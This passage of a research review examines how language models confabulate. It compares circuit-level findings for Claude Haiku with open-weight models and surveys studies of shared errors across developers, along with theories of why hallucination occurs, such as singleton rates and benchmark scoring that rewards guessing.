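Lindsey and colleagues say their results corroborate those of Ferrando and colleagues on Gemma 2. The table applies the four senses of sharing to Haiku and the open-weight models.

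| Sense | What matches | What differs | What these studies did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Haiku and Gemma 2 2B abstain on some unfamiliar names and confabulate on other questions | Qwen3-1.7B abstained only on questions about recent events in Kazei's benchmark | How often Haiku and an open-weight model abstain on the same questions |
| Same algorithm | Signals of unfamiliarity favour abstention, and signals of recognition can oppose it | Steering towards an answer works better in Haiku, and steering towards abstention works better in Gemma and Llama | Whether the dialogue format itself promotes abstention in Gemma or Llama |
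| Same features | Researchers found features for known and unknown names in Haiku, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 | Unclear, because the teams used different tools to find them | Whether a feature from one model works in another after a linear map |
| Same components | No match established | No difference established | Whether Haiku has counterparts to Gemma's fact-fetching attention heads |

Haiku and Gemma 2 2B match most closely in their algorithm, which is the sense of sharing that premise 2 requires. Researchers made both models invent a fact about an unfamiliar person by activating features associated with known names. They also increased confabulation or reduced abstention in both models by weakening the signal for unfamiliar names.

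The interventions worked differently in Haiku than in the open-weight models. Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B decline a question about a well-known basketball player by adding its unknown-name feature. Lindsey and colleagues tried something similar with Michael Jordan in Haiku, but it failed. The known-name feature only slightly reduced abstention in Gemma and did not reduce it in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the "known answer" features readily produced confabulation in Haiku.

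The models may weigh the two signals differently, or the difference may come from the methods. Ferrando and colleagues pushed the activations strongly along a single feature's direction, while Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features from a different kind of network. Some of the Haiku features are also for knowing an answer, and these may affect abstention more directly than a feature for recognising a name. A fair comparison would use the same tool, questions and relative intervention strength in each model.

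There is less evidence for comparing individual components. Lindsey and colleagues took Haiku's attention patterns as given, without explaining what produced them, so their graphs can't show whether an unfamiliar name weakens the attention heads that fetch facts, as Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

### Whether abstention is the default

Haiku abstains unless recognizing the subject makes it answer. Kazei thinks Qwen3-1.7B does the reverse, answering unless something makes it abstain. In terms of the inequality above, the difference could be smaller than it sounds.

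"Abstention is the default" means that *D* exceeds *P* when the model has no signal about the name either way. "Answering is the default" means that *P* exceeds *D* in that case. Two models could therefore share an algorithm, combining the same four influences in the same way, and still have opposite defaults because training made *D* larger in one of them.

One detail from Kazei's study fits this view. The autoencoder feature that most directly produces the opening words of Qwen's abstentions was active in every abstention, but also in 49% of the wrong answers. So in many confabulations, Qwen seems to have had a tendency to abstain that was too weak to stop it from answering. But the feature is a rough indicator, because it promotes the word "as", which can also begin an answer.

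The Haiku findings also complicate the earlier evidence from Gemma. Gemma abstained much less after Ferrando and colleagues removed its unknown-name direction, which suggests that it doesn't strongly abstain by default. But Anthropic reports that suppressing the unfamiliar-name features makes Haiku confabulate too, even though its researchers consider abstention to be Haiku's default. The two interventions may not be equivalent, because Ferrando and colleagues removed the signal, whereas Lindsey and colleagues went further in the Dallas experiment and set features to negative values. Setting Haiku's unfamiliar-name features to exactly zero would show whether *D* is enough on its own.

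A larger study provides more evidence that open-weight models lean towards answering. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They measured each model's preference just before its first token:

Δ = score of the best token that begins an answer − score of the best token that begins an abstention

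The model tends to answer when Δ is zero or more and to abstain when Δ is negative. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. For questions with no supportable answer, Δ was still zero or more in 27% of cases on average.

Nguyen and colleagues then attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP layer, and trained the gates to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They kept the parts whose gates stayed open under pressure to close, or stayed closed under pressure to open, which were about 5% of the parts in a typical model. The parts that promote answering were mostly in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. Even when a model finally abstained, the first 80% of its layers favoured answering, and the balance shifted towards abstention only after that.

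This resembles Kazei's account, in which the model begins to answer and a separate signal has to stop it. But it contradicts the Haiku circuit less directly than it seems to. An unfamiliar-name signal in a middle layer may act through later layers, and its effect would then appear late in a running total of each layer's direct effect on the output. Also, none of the benchmarks specifically tested unfamiliar names. Some questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

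The labels also don't fully describe what the parts do. Removing the parts that promote answering turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers and only 3.4% of answers into abstentions, the opposite of the expected effect. Nguyen and colleagues think these parts also help a model tell the two kinds of question apart.

High abstention rates don't establish a default either. Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Haiku because it abstained on nearly all the recent-events questions it didn't answer correctly. *Abstention geometry*, a forum post about the related Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the model abstained on only 24.4% of unanswerable questions, although a linear probe could identify these questions from its activations with 97.4% balanced accuracy. The models and questions differ, but abstention that depends so heavily on the kind of question can hardly be called a default.

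### Whether post-training explains the difference

Haiku's default most plausibly comes from post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues think that guessing comes naturally from learning to predict text and that later training teaches the assistant to avoid it. The direct connection from dialogue-format features to "can't answer" features fits this explanation, because the model sees that format mainly during post-training.

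Anthropic's researchers found similar evidence in their work on harmful requests. When they trained feature dictionaries using only text like that used in the first stage of training, they found very few refusal features. They suggest that the model first learns about separate kinds of harm and that later training connects these to a general feature for harmful requests. Abstention could develop similarly, with early training producing signals for unfamiliar names and later training connecting them to an apology. The Gemma evidence is consistent with this, since Ferrando and colleagues used features from the base model to control abstention in the chat model.

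Haiku still had its post-trained weights when it guessed about pickleball without the dialogue markers, so the experiment didn't compare the model before and after post-training. The task also changed from answering a question to finishing a sentence. The result shows that Haiku's abstention depends on context, but not how that dependence arose.

Context can also change the default within the assistant format. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary research notes, Isaac Kauvar describes asking Haiku for the square root of 27. Instructed to act as a preschool student, it replied that it didn't know, but without that instruction it correctly gave 3√3. The note's evidence is a single attribution graph, in which features for speaking as a child and a feature for problems that are hard to solve promoted "I don't know". Haiku knew the answer, so this was not abstention in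 the sense used here, but it shows that the model can produce the same words for reasons other than ignorance.

To test the post-training explanation, researchers could take one base model, give copies of it different kinds of abstention training, and compare the resulting circuits. If the copies recognised unfamiliar names in the same way but had different defaults, post-training would be the likely cause. Comparing Haiku with Qwen isn't enough, because they also differ in data, design and developer.

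### Later work on Claude, GPT and Gemini

Anthropic has since developed a method, the Jacobian lens, that could make such comparisons easier. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the method and includes examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the work. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory about the small share of brain activity that people can describe and reason with.

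The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer *l*, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(*l*)

Multiplying an activation by *J*(*l*) and passing the result through the model's output layer gives a score for every token. The few highest-scoring tokens form a list of words that may not appear in the model's output. For instance, when Sonnet 4.5 read code containing a bug, the lens showed that the model had detected it.

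*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also compares a base model with its post-trained version. After post-training, the assistant's reactions, such as safety concerns, appeared in the activations while the model was still reading the user's message. The Haiku study lacks this kind of before-and-after comparison. The result supports the idea that post-training ties internal signals to the assistant's role, but it doesn't establish that abstention develops this way.

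To study confabulation, a researcher could run the lens on questions about Batkin and Karpathy and check whether words such as "unknown" score highly for one and not the other. Lens results for open models are already available. Because the lens outputs a list of words, the researcher could roughly compare Claude and Gemma without a linear map between their activations. But the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of a model's layers.

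Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a comparable account of confabulation inside a GPT or Gemini model, though both have contributed to research on circuits. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts tools for studying model internals, lists work from both companies. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides autoencoders and transcoders for the open-weight Gemma 3, and OpenAI has worked on weight-sparse transformers, which are built to have more readable circuits. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. The methods are therefore not exclusive to Anthropic, and Google or OpenAI could apply them to their closed models.

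### Why Haiku can't stand in for other closed models

Haiku's circuit may not carry over to newer versions of Claude. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model, so internal organisation can change with scale. Lindsey and colleagues also conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated ways of tracking what they know. If so, a newer Claude might distinguish recognising Karpathy from knowing his papers, and the error traced in Haiku would be rarer or have a different cause.

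The gap is wider for GPT and Gemini, which have different training data and post-training. Some parts of Haiku's circuit are also more likely to recur than others. Distinguishing familiar names from unfamiliar ones helps any model that learns from text about people, and researchers have found signals of this kind in Gemma and Llama as well as Haiku. The link from the dialogue format to "can't answer" probably depends much more on how Anthropic trained its assistant. A GPT or Gemini model could recognise an unfamiliar name much as Haiku does and still answer by default, as Kazei believes Qwen does.

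## Whether models from different developers make the same errors

Anthropic has traced how one Claude model confabulates, but outsiders can compare GPT and Gemini with other models only by their answers. Premise 3 is that closed models fail in ways similar to open-weight ones. Two models could be similar in how often they answer falsely, which questions they get wrong, or which wrong answers they give. Most of the evidence concerns the last of these, usually on multiple-choice tests, because a program can easily mark and match the answers. But this may be the least informative of the three comparisons for confabulation.

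### Questions about invented concepts

An early study seems to show that different models confabulate in similar ways. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist. The models were GPT-3.5, three versions of GPT-4, four models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations, three Mistral models and two Llama 3 models. Each model wrote 20 questions in each of 17 subjects, from mathematics to religion, and marked one of the four options as correct. For example, GPT-4o asked which celestial event heralds the return of the "Enlightened Sage Paulasha" in the "Zorban faith". All 13 models then answered the questions in fresh sessions, with the options shuffled.

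Such a question has no factual answer, so random guessing would match the marked answer 25% of the time. The models averaged 54%, and every pairing of a question-writing model with an answering model scored above 25%. Scores were usually highest when a model answered its own questions or those written by a model from the same family. In a second version, the question-writing model first wrote a paragraph about the concept and then based a question on it. The average rose to 86%, although the answering models never saw the paragraph.

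The wording of the options partly revealed which one was marked as the answer. In the questions written from a paragraph, most writers made the marked option the longest of the four more than half the time. But the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the longest option, or by choosing the option to which an open-weight model gave the highest probability as a reply. The second method was right for only about a third of the stand-alone questions. The researchers did much worse than the models when they tried 340 of the questions.

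Zhou and colleagues suspect that the cause is the models' training text. Models from before ChatGPT, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, scored at or barely above chance. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as their chat versions. Neither size nor post-training therefore seems necessary, so the training text is the most likely source, though most developers keep it private. The researchers also propose a "warm-up" effect. When a model wrote five questions in a row, the later ones were easier for other models, as if its text were becoming more predictable to all of them.

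The result is weaker evidence for premise 3 than it looks. The answering models only recognised which of four invented answers another model would prefer, and a model might do that without ever producing the same answer itself. The prompt also told them to choose a letter, so they could abstain only by disobeying it.

A more relevant side experiment asked the models directly whether a paragraph described a real concept, and they could often tell that it was fictional. When the researchers instead added a fifth option saying that the concept does not exist, the models chose it much less often. The models apparently had some information that should have stopped them from answering but didn't. Interventions on Gemma and Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly suggest that a signal of unfamiliarity can be present but too weak to cause abstention. The side experiment can't show whether the other models have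 the same kind of signal.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

Questions with real answers allow a more direct comparison. Error agreement measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It leaves out questions that either model answers correctly, because two accurate models will agree on most of those regardless of how similar their errors are.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used existing answers to exam-style multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. HuggingFace's had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. Helm matters more here because many of its models are closed, while HuggingFace's are open.

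On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On HuggingFace the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Nearly every pair of models on Helm, and every pair on HuggingFace, agreed more often than they would have by chance.

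Kim, Garg and colleagues then used a regression to estimate what makes some pairs of models agree more than others. The table shows the sum of their coefficients for several kinds of pair, with the other regression terms at baseline.

| Pair of models | Error agreement on Helm | Error agreement on HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different developers | 60% | 40% |
| Average accuracy, same developer | 62% | 46% |
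| Average accuracy, same developer and base architecture | Not estimated | 54% |
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy, different developers | 74% | 45% |

On Helm, accuracy matters far more than having the same developer in how much two models' errors agree. Two accurate models from rival companies agree on their errors more than two average models from one company. On HuggingFace, having the same developer matters more than accuracy. The regression for Helm couldn't include architecture because it is often secret for closed models. In a third test, 20 models from five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, rated how well résumés fitted jobs. More accurate models again made more similar errors, and having the same developer had no clear effect.

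If more capable models make more similar errors, the best GPT, Claude and Gemini models might resemble each other more than they resemble the small open-weight models in the interpretability studies. But strong models get the easy questions right, so the ones they get wrong tend to have a particularly tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. That would make two strong models' errors more similar even if the models worked quite differently.

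Models from different companies may also not be independent. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

### Attractive wrong options

Comparing models with random choice exaggerates how much they have in common, because exam writers design wrong options to tempt people who don't know the answer. Suppose that one of three wrong options is tempting, and that any model that fails the question chooses it 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. Two models that fail independently will agree with probability

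0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.59

That is almost exactly the average on Helm. The two models in this example share only a tendency to favor the same plausible option, as many students would. To show that models resemble each other beyond this, researchers need a chance level that accounts for some options being more tempting than others.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ding used the answer that each model gave most often over repeated runs. On 15 questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, and on 10 of these they chose the same wrong option, an error agreement of 67%.

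For the chance level, Ding allowed for the fact that models prefer some letters to others. GPT-4.1, for instance, chose D only about 15% of the time, even after he shuffled the options. He kept each model's wrong letters but shuffled which question each letter belonged to, then counted the matches. Over many shuffles, the two models agreed 31% of the time, or on fewer than 5 of the 15 questions. A standard way to express the excess is to divide it by the largest excess possible:

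(0.67 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.52

So the two models went about half of the way from chance to complete agreement. The other comparisons gave similar results:

| Claude model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Error agreement | Chance level | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

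The samples are small. With 15 shared errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 67% figure is roughly 42% to 85%. The three comparisons also use the same GPT-4.1 answers, so they aren't independent evidence. Ding calls the test exploratory and notes that he couldn't control the sampling temperature for Claude. For GPT-4.1, he relied on runs by graduate students who hadn't recorded the exact model version. All four models failed six of the questions. On one of those, they all chose D but the answer key lists B, so the key may be wrong.

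Shuffling letters between questions also controls only for a preference for certain letters. If option C is tempting on one question and option A on another, the shuffle breaks that pattern, so agreement caused by the tempting options counts as excess. The objection about attractive options therefore still applies.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, deal with it more directly. In September 2026 they reported results for 38 open and closed models, or 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair, they estimated how attractive the wrong answers were from the other 36 models, by calculating how often two wrong answers to the same question coincided. Their measure also differs from error agreement in what it divides by:

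*A* = cases where both models give the same wrong answer / cases where at least one model is wrong

κ = (*A* − *A* expected by chance) / (1 − *A* expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The average κ was about 0.14, much lower than the 0.52 for GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

Even this excess may come from models failing the same questions rather than from a shared preference for particular wrong answers. Imagine two models that each fail half of the questions and, when both fail, give the same wrong answer half the time, as other pairs of models do. If they failed independently, both would fail on a third of the questions that at least one failed, so the expected *A* would be 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.17. If they failed exactly the same questions, *A* would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.4, even though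 their choices of wrong answers were no more alike than those of other models. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure combines how often models fail together with how often they choose the same wrong answer.

Tieman and Markou also found that κ was related to how the models write. They gathered 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and tested how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's, after adjusting for how often each character appears. Average κ was 0.167 for the pairs whose text was most similar by this measure and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference on its own (0.141 against 0.139). Habits in ordinary writing can help predict which models will fail together, but they say that this does not reveal the models' internal computations.

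The highest figure comes from a legal benchmark. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open-weight models, on 305 four-option questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

It is hard to judge how strongly the 87% average supports shared errors, because the researchers don't report how much agreement to expect by chance. That depends on how they calculated the average. If 87% is the rate at which pairs of failing models agree, random choice would give 33%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models choosing at random would average 67%, and a question that only one model failed would count as 100%. Some of the hardest questions were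 also defective or unfair. Two referred to a document that the models hadn't received, and another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 belonged with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This grouping may partly reflect accuracy, because the comparison includes correct answers. Opus was right on 86.9% of the questions and Gemini on 90.5%, so their correct answers must overlap on at least 77% of the questions. Sonnet was right on 80.3%, so its correct answers could overlap with those of Opus on as few as 67%.

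### Shared misconceptions and arbitrary inventions

Multiple-choice tests have a more basic problem that a better chance level would not fix. They supply the false answers, whereas a model that confabulates has to produce its own. Two models that share a confabulation circuit would probably still produce different false answers.

Two models with the same confabulation circuit can still give different wrong answers. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday and picks one of 365 dates at random, a second model with exactly the same circuit will pick the same date, on average, only once in 365 questions. Real models are less random than this, but their guesses do vary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an open model that was asked the same question three times and told to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which were wrong. When one model's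 wrong answers vary like this, there is little reason to expect another model to give the same ones.

Farquhar and colleagues exclude misconceptions from confabulation. If many web pages repeat a false claim, models from several developers can learn it and state it consistently. The errors that GPT-4.1 and Claude shared in Ding's test were of this consistent kind. On those questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in about 85% of its runs, and the Claude models did so in about 78%.

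If the answers models invent are arbitrary, agreement between their errors may mostly measure shared misconceptions. High agreement is then weak evidence about confabulation, and low agreement is expected whether or not the models share a confabulation circuit. Open-ended questions don't solve this problem just by replacing multiple choice, but they do show whether invented answers are as arbitrary as this argument assumes.

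### Invented citations and software packages

The assumption holds up well for academic citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports an experiment in which several models were asked for references, with each prompt run three times. Of the references that a model gave in only one run, 28.6% matched real publications, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in two or three runs. Similarly, 87.4% of the titles that two models cited were real. Some of the remaining 12.6% may be inventions that two models share, and others may be real papers that the search failed to find.

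When models agree on a citation, it is usually because both have learned accurate information about it. A shared tendency to invent the same citations would produce almost the opposite pattern.

The names of invented software packages are less arbitrary. When people ask for help with code, models sometimes recommend installing a package that does not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compares the names that recent models invented. For each pair of models, it divides the number of names both invented by the number that either invented. The average overlap was 0.219. If two models invented equally many names, an overlap of 0.219 would mean that about 36% of each model's names also appeared on the other's list.

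| Pair of models | Overlap of invented names |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.342 |
| Average pair | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.176 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.173 |

Random strings would almost never match, so these invented package names follow some common pattern. The two models with the most overlap, an open-weight and a closed model from different developers, had 344 of 1,005 names in common. The cause could be shared training data or similar naming habits, and *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* could not distinguish them. Package names are often short and descriptive, so two models guessing the name of a package for the same task may well produce the same one. This overlap shows that both models have learned how programmers name things, but it doesn't explain why either model guessed instead of abstaining.

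Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same developer, but their inventions overlapped about as little as those of Haiku and Gemini. If shared inventions were a good sign of shared circuits, the two Claude models' inventions should probably have overlapped more.

*HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, measures how often two models hallucinate on the same question, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet overlapped by 61.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 by 65.8%. GPT-5 overlapped with most other models by less than 35%.

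This comparison suits premise 3 better, because two models with a similar circuit should confabulate in similar situations even if they invent different things. Together with the package study, it suggests that related models can do this, though the two studies used different tasks and possibly different Claude versions. But the overlap in which questions models get wrong also rises with the number of errors. A model that hallucinates on most questions will overlap with almost any other, and GPT-5's figures may be low only because it made fewer errors. Models also tend to lack the same obscure facts because few web pages mention them (see "Other explanations for similar errors").

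### Different rates of invention and abstention

Models give false answers at very different rates. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 models in which the share of hallucinated citations ranged from 14% to 95%, depending on the model. If closed and open-weight models shared a confabulation circuit that operated in the same way, one might expect their rates to be similar.

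The spread between models was similar on questions about Colombian law. In their written answers, the 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested cited 5,140 laws, rulings and other legal norms by number. Of GPT-5.4's citations, 90.3% were correct, compared with 23.1% for Nvidia's Nemotron 49B, an open-weight model derived from Llama. Most of the incorrect citations were to real norms that did not support the claim, and only 1.6% of all citations were to norms that don't exist. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, but compared with legal experts' blind scores on a sample, it was harsher on its own answers than on other models'.

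For software packages, size accounts for some of the variation. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports results for eight open-weight models in several programming languages:

| Family | Invented packages, smaller model | Invented packages, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 39.2% | 20.9% |
| Gemma | 38.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen | 47.9% | 27.6% |

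In every family, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower than the smaller model's, while the families differed from each other by about 10 points at most. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found rates of only 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.09% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because the prompts differed and the rates depend heavily on how inventions are counted. Counting modules that come with a programming language as inventions would have raised the average for the open-weight models from 24.7% to 32.3%.

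A false-answer rate combines two things that premise 3 needs to keep apart. Ignoring lucky guesses, it is

false answers = share of questions the model can't answer × share of those it answers anyway

Two models can have the same false-answer rate but abstain at different rates. A model that lacks 60% of the facts and answers half of the questions about them gives 30% false answers, as does a model that lacks 30% of the facts and never abstains. Two models that are equally likely to answer when they lack a fact will have very different false-answer rates if one has stored many more facts. Size probably affects the package figures partly in this way, since larger models can store more facts.

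The second factor, how often a model declines to answer, is closer to what a confabulation circuit controls, and it also differs between models. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, it depended mostly on which model was answering the stand-alone questions, and hardly at all on which had written them. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, from three different developers, often declined. The open-weight models Kazei tested differed just as widely in how often they abstained. The kind of fictional question also mattered. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of Zhou and colleagues' stand-alone questions but 87% of those written from a paragraph, which nearly all the other models never declined to answer.

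Models that share an algorithm can still have opposite defaults, as Haiku and Qwen may, so these differences don't refute a shared algorithm. They do rule out a simple version of premise 3, in which a closed model would confabulate about as often as an open-weight one and on the same questions. The behaviour supports a more modest conclusion, that models from every developer in these studies sometimes invent answers, that their weak spots partly overlap, and that how readily they abstain varies from model to model.

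A single model can vary as much between settings as two models from different companies. *The Character of Confabulation* describes tests of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open-weight model that can write out its reasoning before answering. With reasoning switched off, it declined to answer 69% of general-knowledge questions. With reasoning switched on, it attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them, while its accuracy rose from 3% to 17%. The weights were the same in both conditions. If a researcher compared a GPT model that reasons before answering with a Claude model that doesn't, a difference in how often they decline to answer could come from that setting alone.

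## Other explanations for similar errors

Models from different developers all sometimes invent answers, and they get some of the same questions wrong. Premise 4 is that such similar failures are good evidence of a similar mechanism. The more often models with different mechanisms would also fail in these ways, the weaker that evidence is.

Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance that two models share a confabulation circuit, and expects models that share one to fail alike 90% of the time. If models with different circuits would fail alike only 20% of the time, similar failures should raise the researcher's estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%. If they would do so 80% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 53%. Nobody knows the real figures, but several causes make similar failures likely even in models that work differently.

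### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces some false answers to the statistics of the training data. No pattern links a person's name to their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can't work it out. But the model has learned that a date usually follows "was born on", so it produces one.

To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species that appear there only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Likewise, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, called the singleton rate, estimates how often the model will meet a fact it has never seen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language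 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the argument, give this lower limit on false answers:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

- err is the model's rate of false answers when people ask about each fact as often as it comes up in the training data.
- sr is the singleton rate.
- |E| is the number of plausible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). For a birthday it is 364.
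- *N* is the number of training examples. This term allows for chance in which examples the data happen to include.
- δ measures poor calibration. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between how often the model produces such answers and how often they occur in the training data.

The inequality holds with at least 99% probability for any learning algorithm, under strong conditions. Each correct answer must be random and unrelated to the others, each fact must have only one wording, and the training data must contain no errors, though it may include "I don't know" answers.

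Now suppose that 20% of the training examples about birthdays are singletons. The term 2/364 takes off about half a percentage point. If the model is perfectly calibrated, so that δ is zero, the limit depends on the number of examples:

| Training examples | Deduction for chance | Minimum rate of false answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
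| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

With 100,000 examples, the lower limit is below zero, so it is uninformative. The usual summary, that the model will invent at least 20% of birthdays, is an approximation for very large datasets. The 20% is a share of examples, not of people. If eight of ten examples mention the same celebrity and the other two each mention a different person, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two of the three people appear only once.

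The proof by Kalai and colleagues relies on the fact that training can't depend on answers missing from the data. The missing birthdays can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. A model asked to sort true dates from false ones for these people would be wrong half the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model's rate of false answers is at least twice its error rate on this sorting task, minus the corrections for |E| and δ. Doubling the error rate of one half on unseen facts gives one, so the overall false-answer rate is at least about as high as the share of unseen facts.

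They also describe a simple program that comes close to the limit. It memorises every answer in the training data. For other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the training data, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. A well-calibrated transformer could hardly do better on such questions. Two systems can therefore confabulate at the same rate even if they compute their answers in completely different ways.

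An earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, also concluded that the cause has nothing to do with the transformer design. *Innovation* (2026) points out that its bound becomes uninformative for a large enough training corpus unless one adds an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. The theory has some experimental support from simulations by Miao and Kearns, summarised in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), in which hallucination changed with the novelty of the training set as predicted.

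The theory covers only base models, and post-training can break the calibration it relies on. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its miscalibration, δ, is large. The theory also fits invented citations poorly. Publications tend to appear many times online, in CVs, journal references and authors' web pages, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models invent references anyway, and suggest that neural networks may be poor at storing them. That explanation concerns a model's internals, so invented citations leave more room for a shared mechanism than invented birthdays do.

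Someone who expects mechanisms to converge can accept the theorem and use it to argue for convergence. A model predicts text better if it can detect when it lacks a fact. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on an unseen birthday is ln 365 ≈ 5.9. If it puts 90% on one arbitrary date and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss is about 8.2. Training therefore rewards any internal signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, in every developer's models. This would explain why Ferrando and colleagues found such a signal in base models. However, many different computations could produce the signal, and training would reward any of them.

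### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers could use post-training to teach models to abstain when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues also claim that common tests discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine work this way. The other, WildBench, may give partial credit for abstaining.

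A penalty would change the incentive. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right pays only when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, or *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always raises the expected score. With a one-point penalty, guessing raises it only when confidence is above 50%, and with a three-point penalty, only when confidence is above 75%.

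Kalai and colleagues gave four closed models 4,326 short factual questions without mentioning a penalty. They report each model's accuracy and its accuracy minus its error rate. The other figures are calculated from these by subtraction and may be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
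| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

They then had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's errors fell from 44% to 14%, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the version that makes three times as many errors. In another test, the prompt stated how much credit the model would get for abstaining. Some prompts offered 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer. At those levels, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

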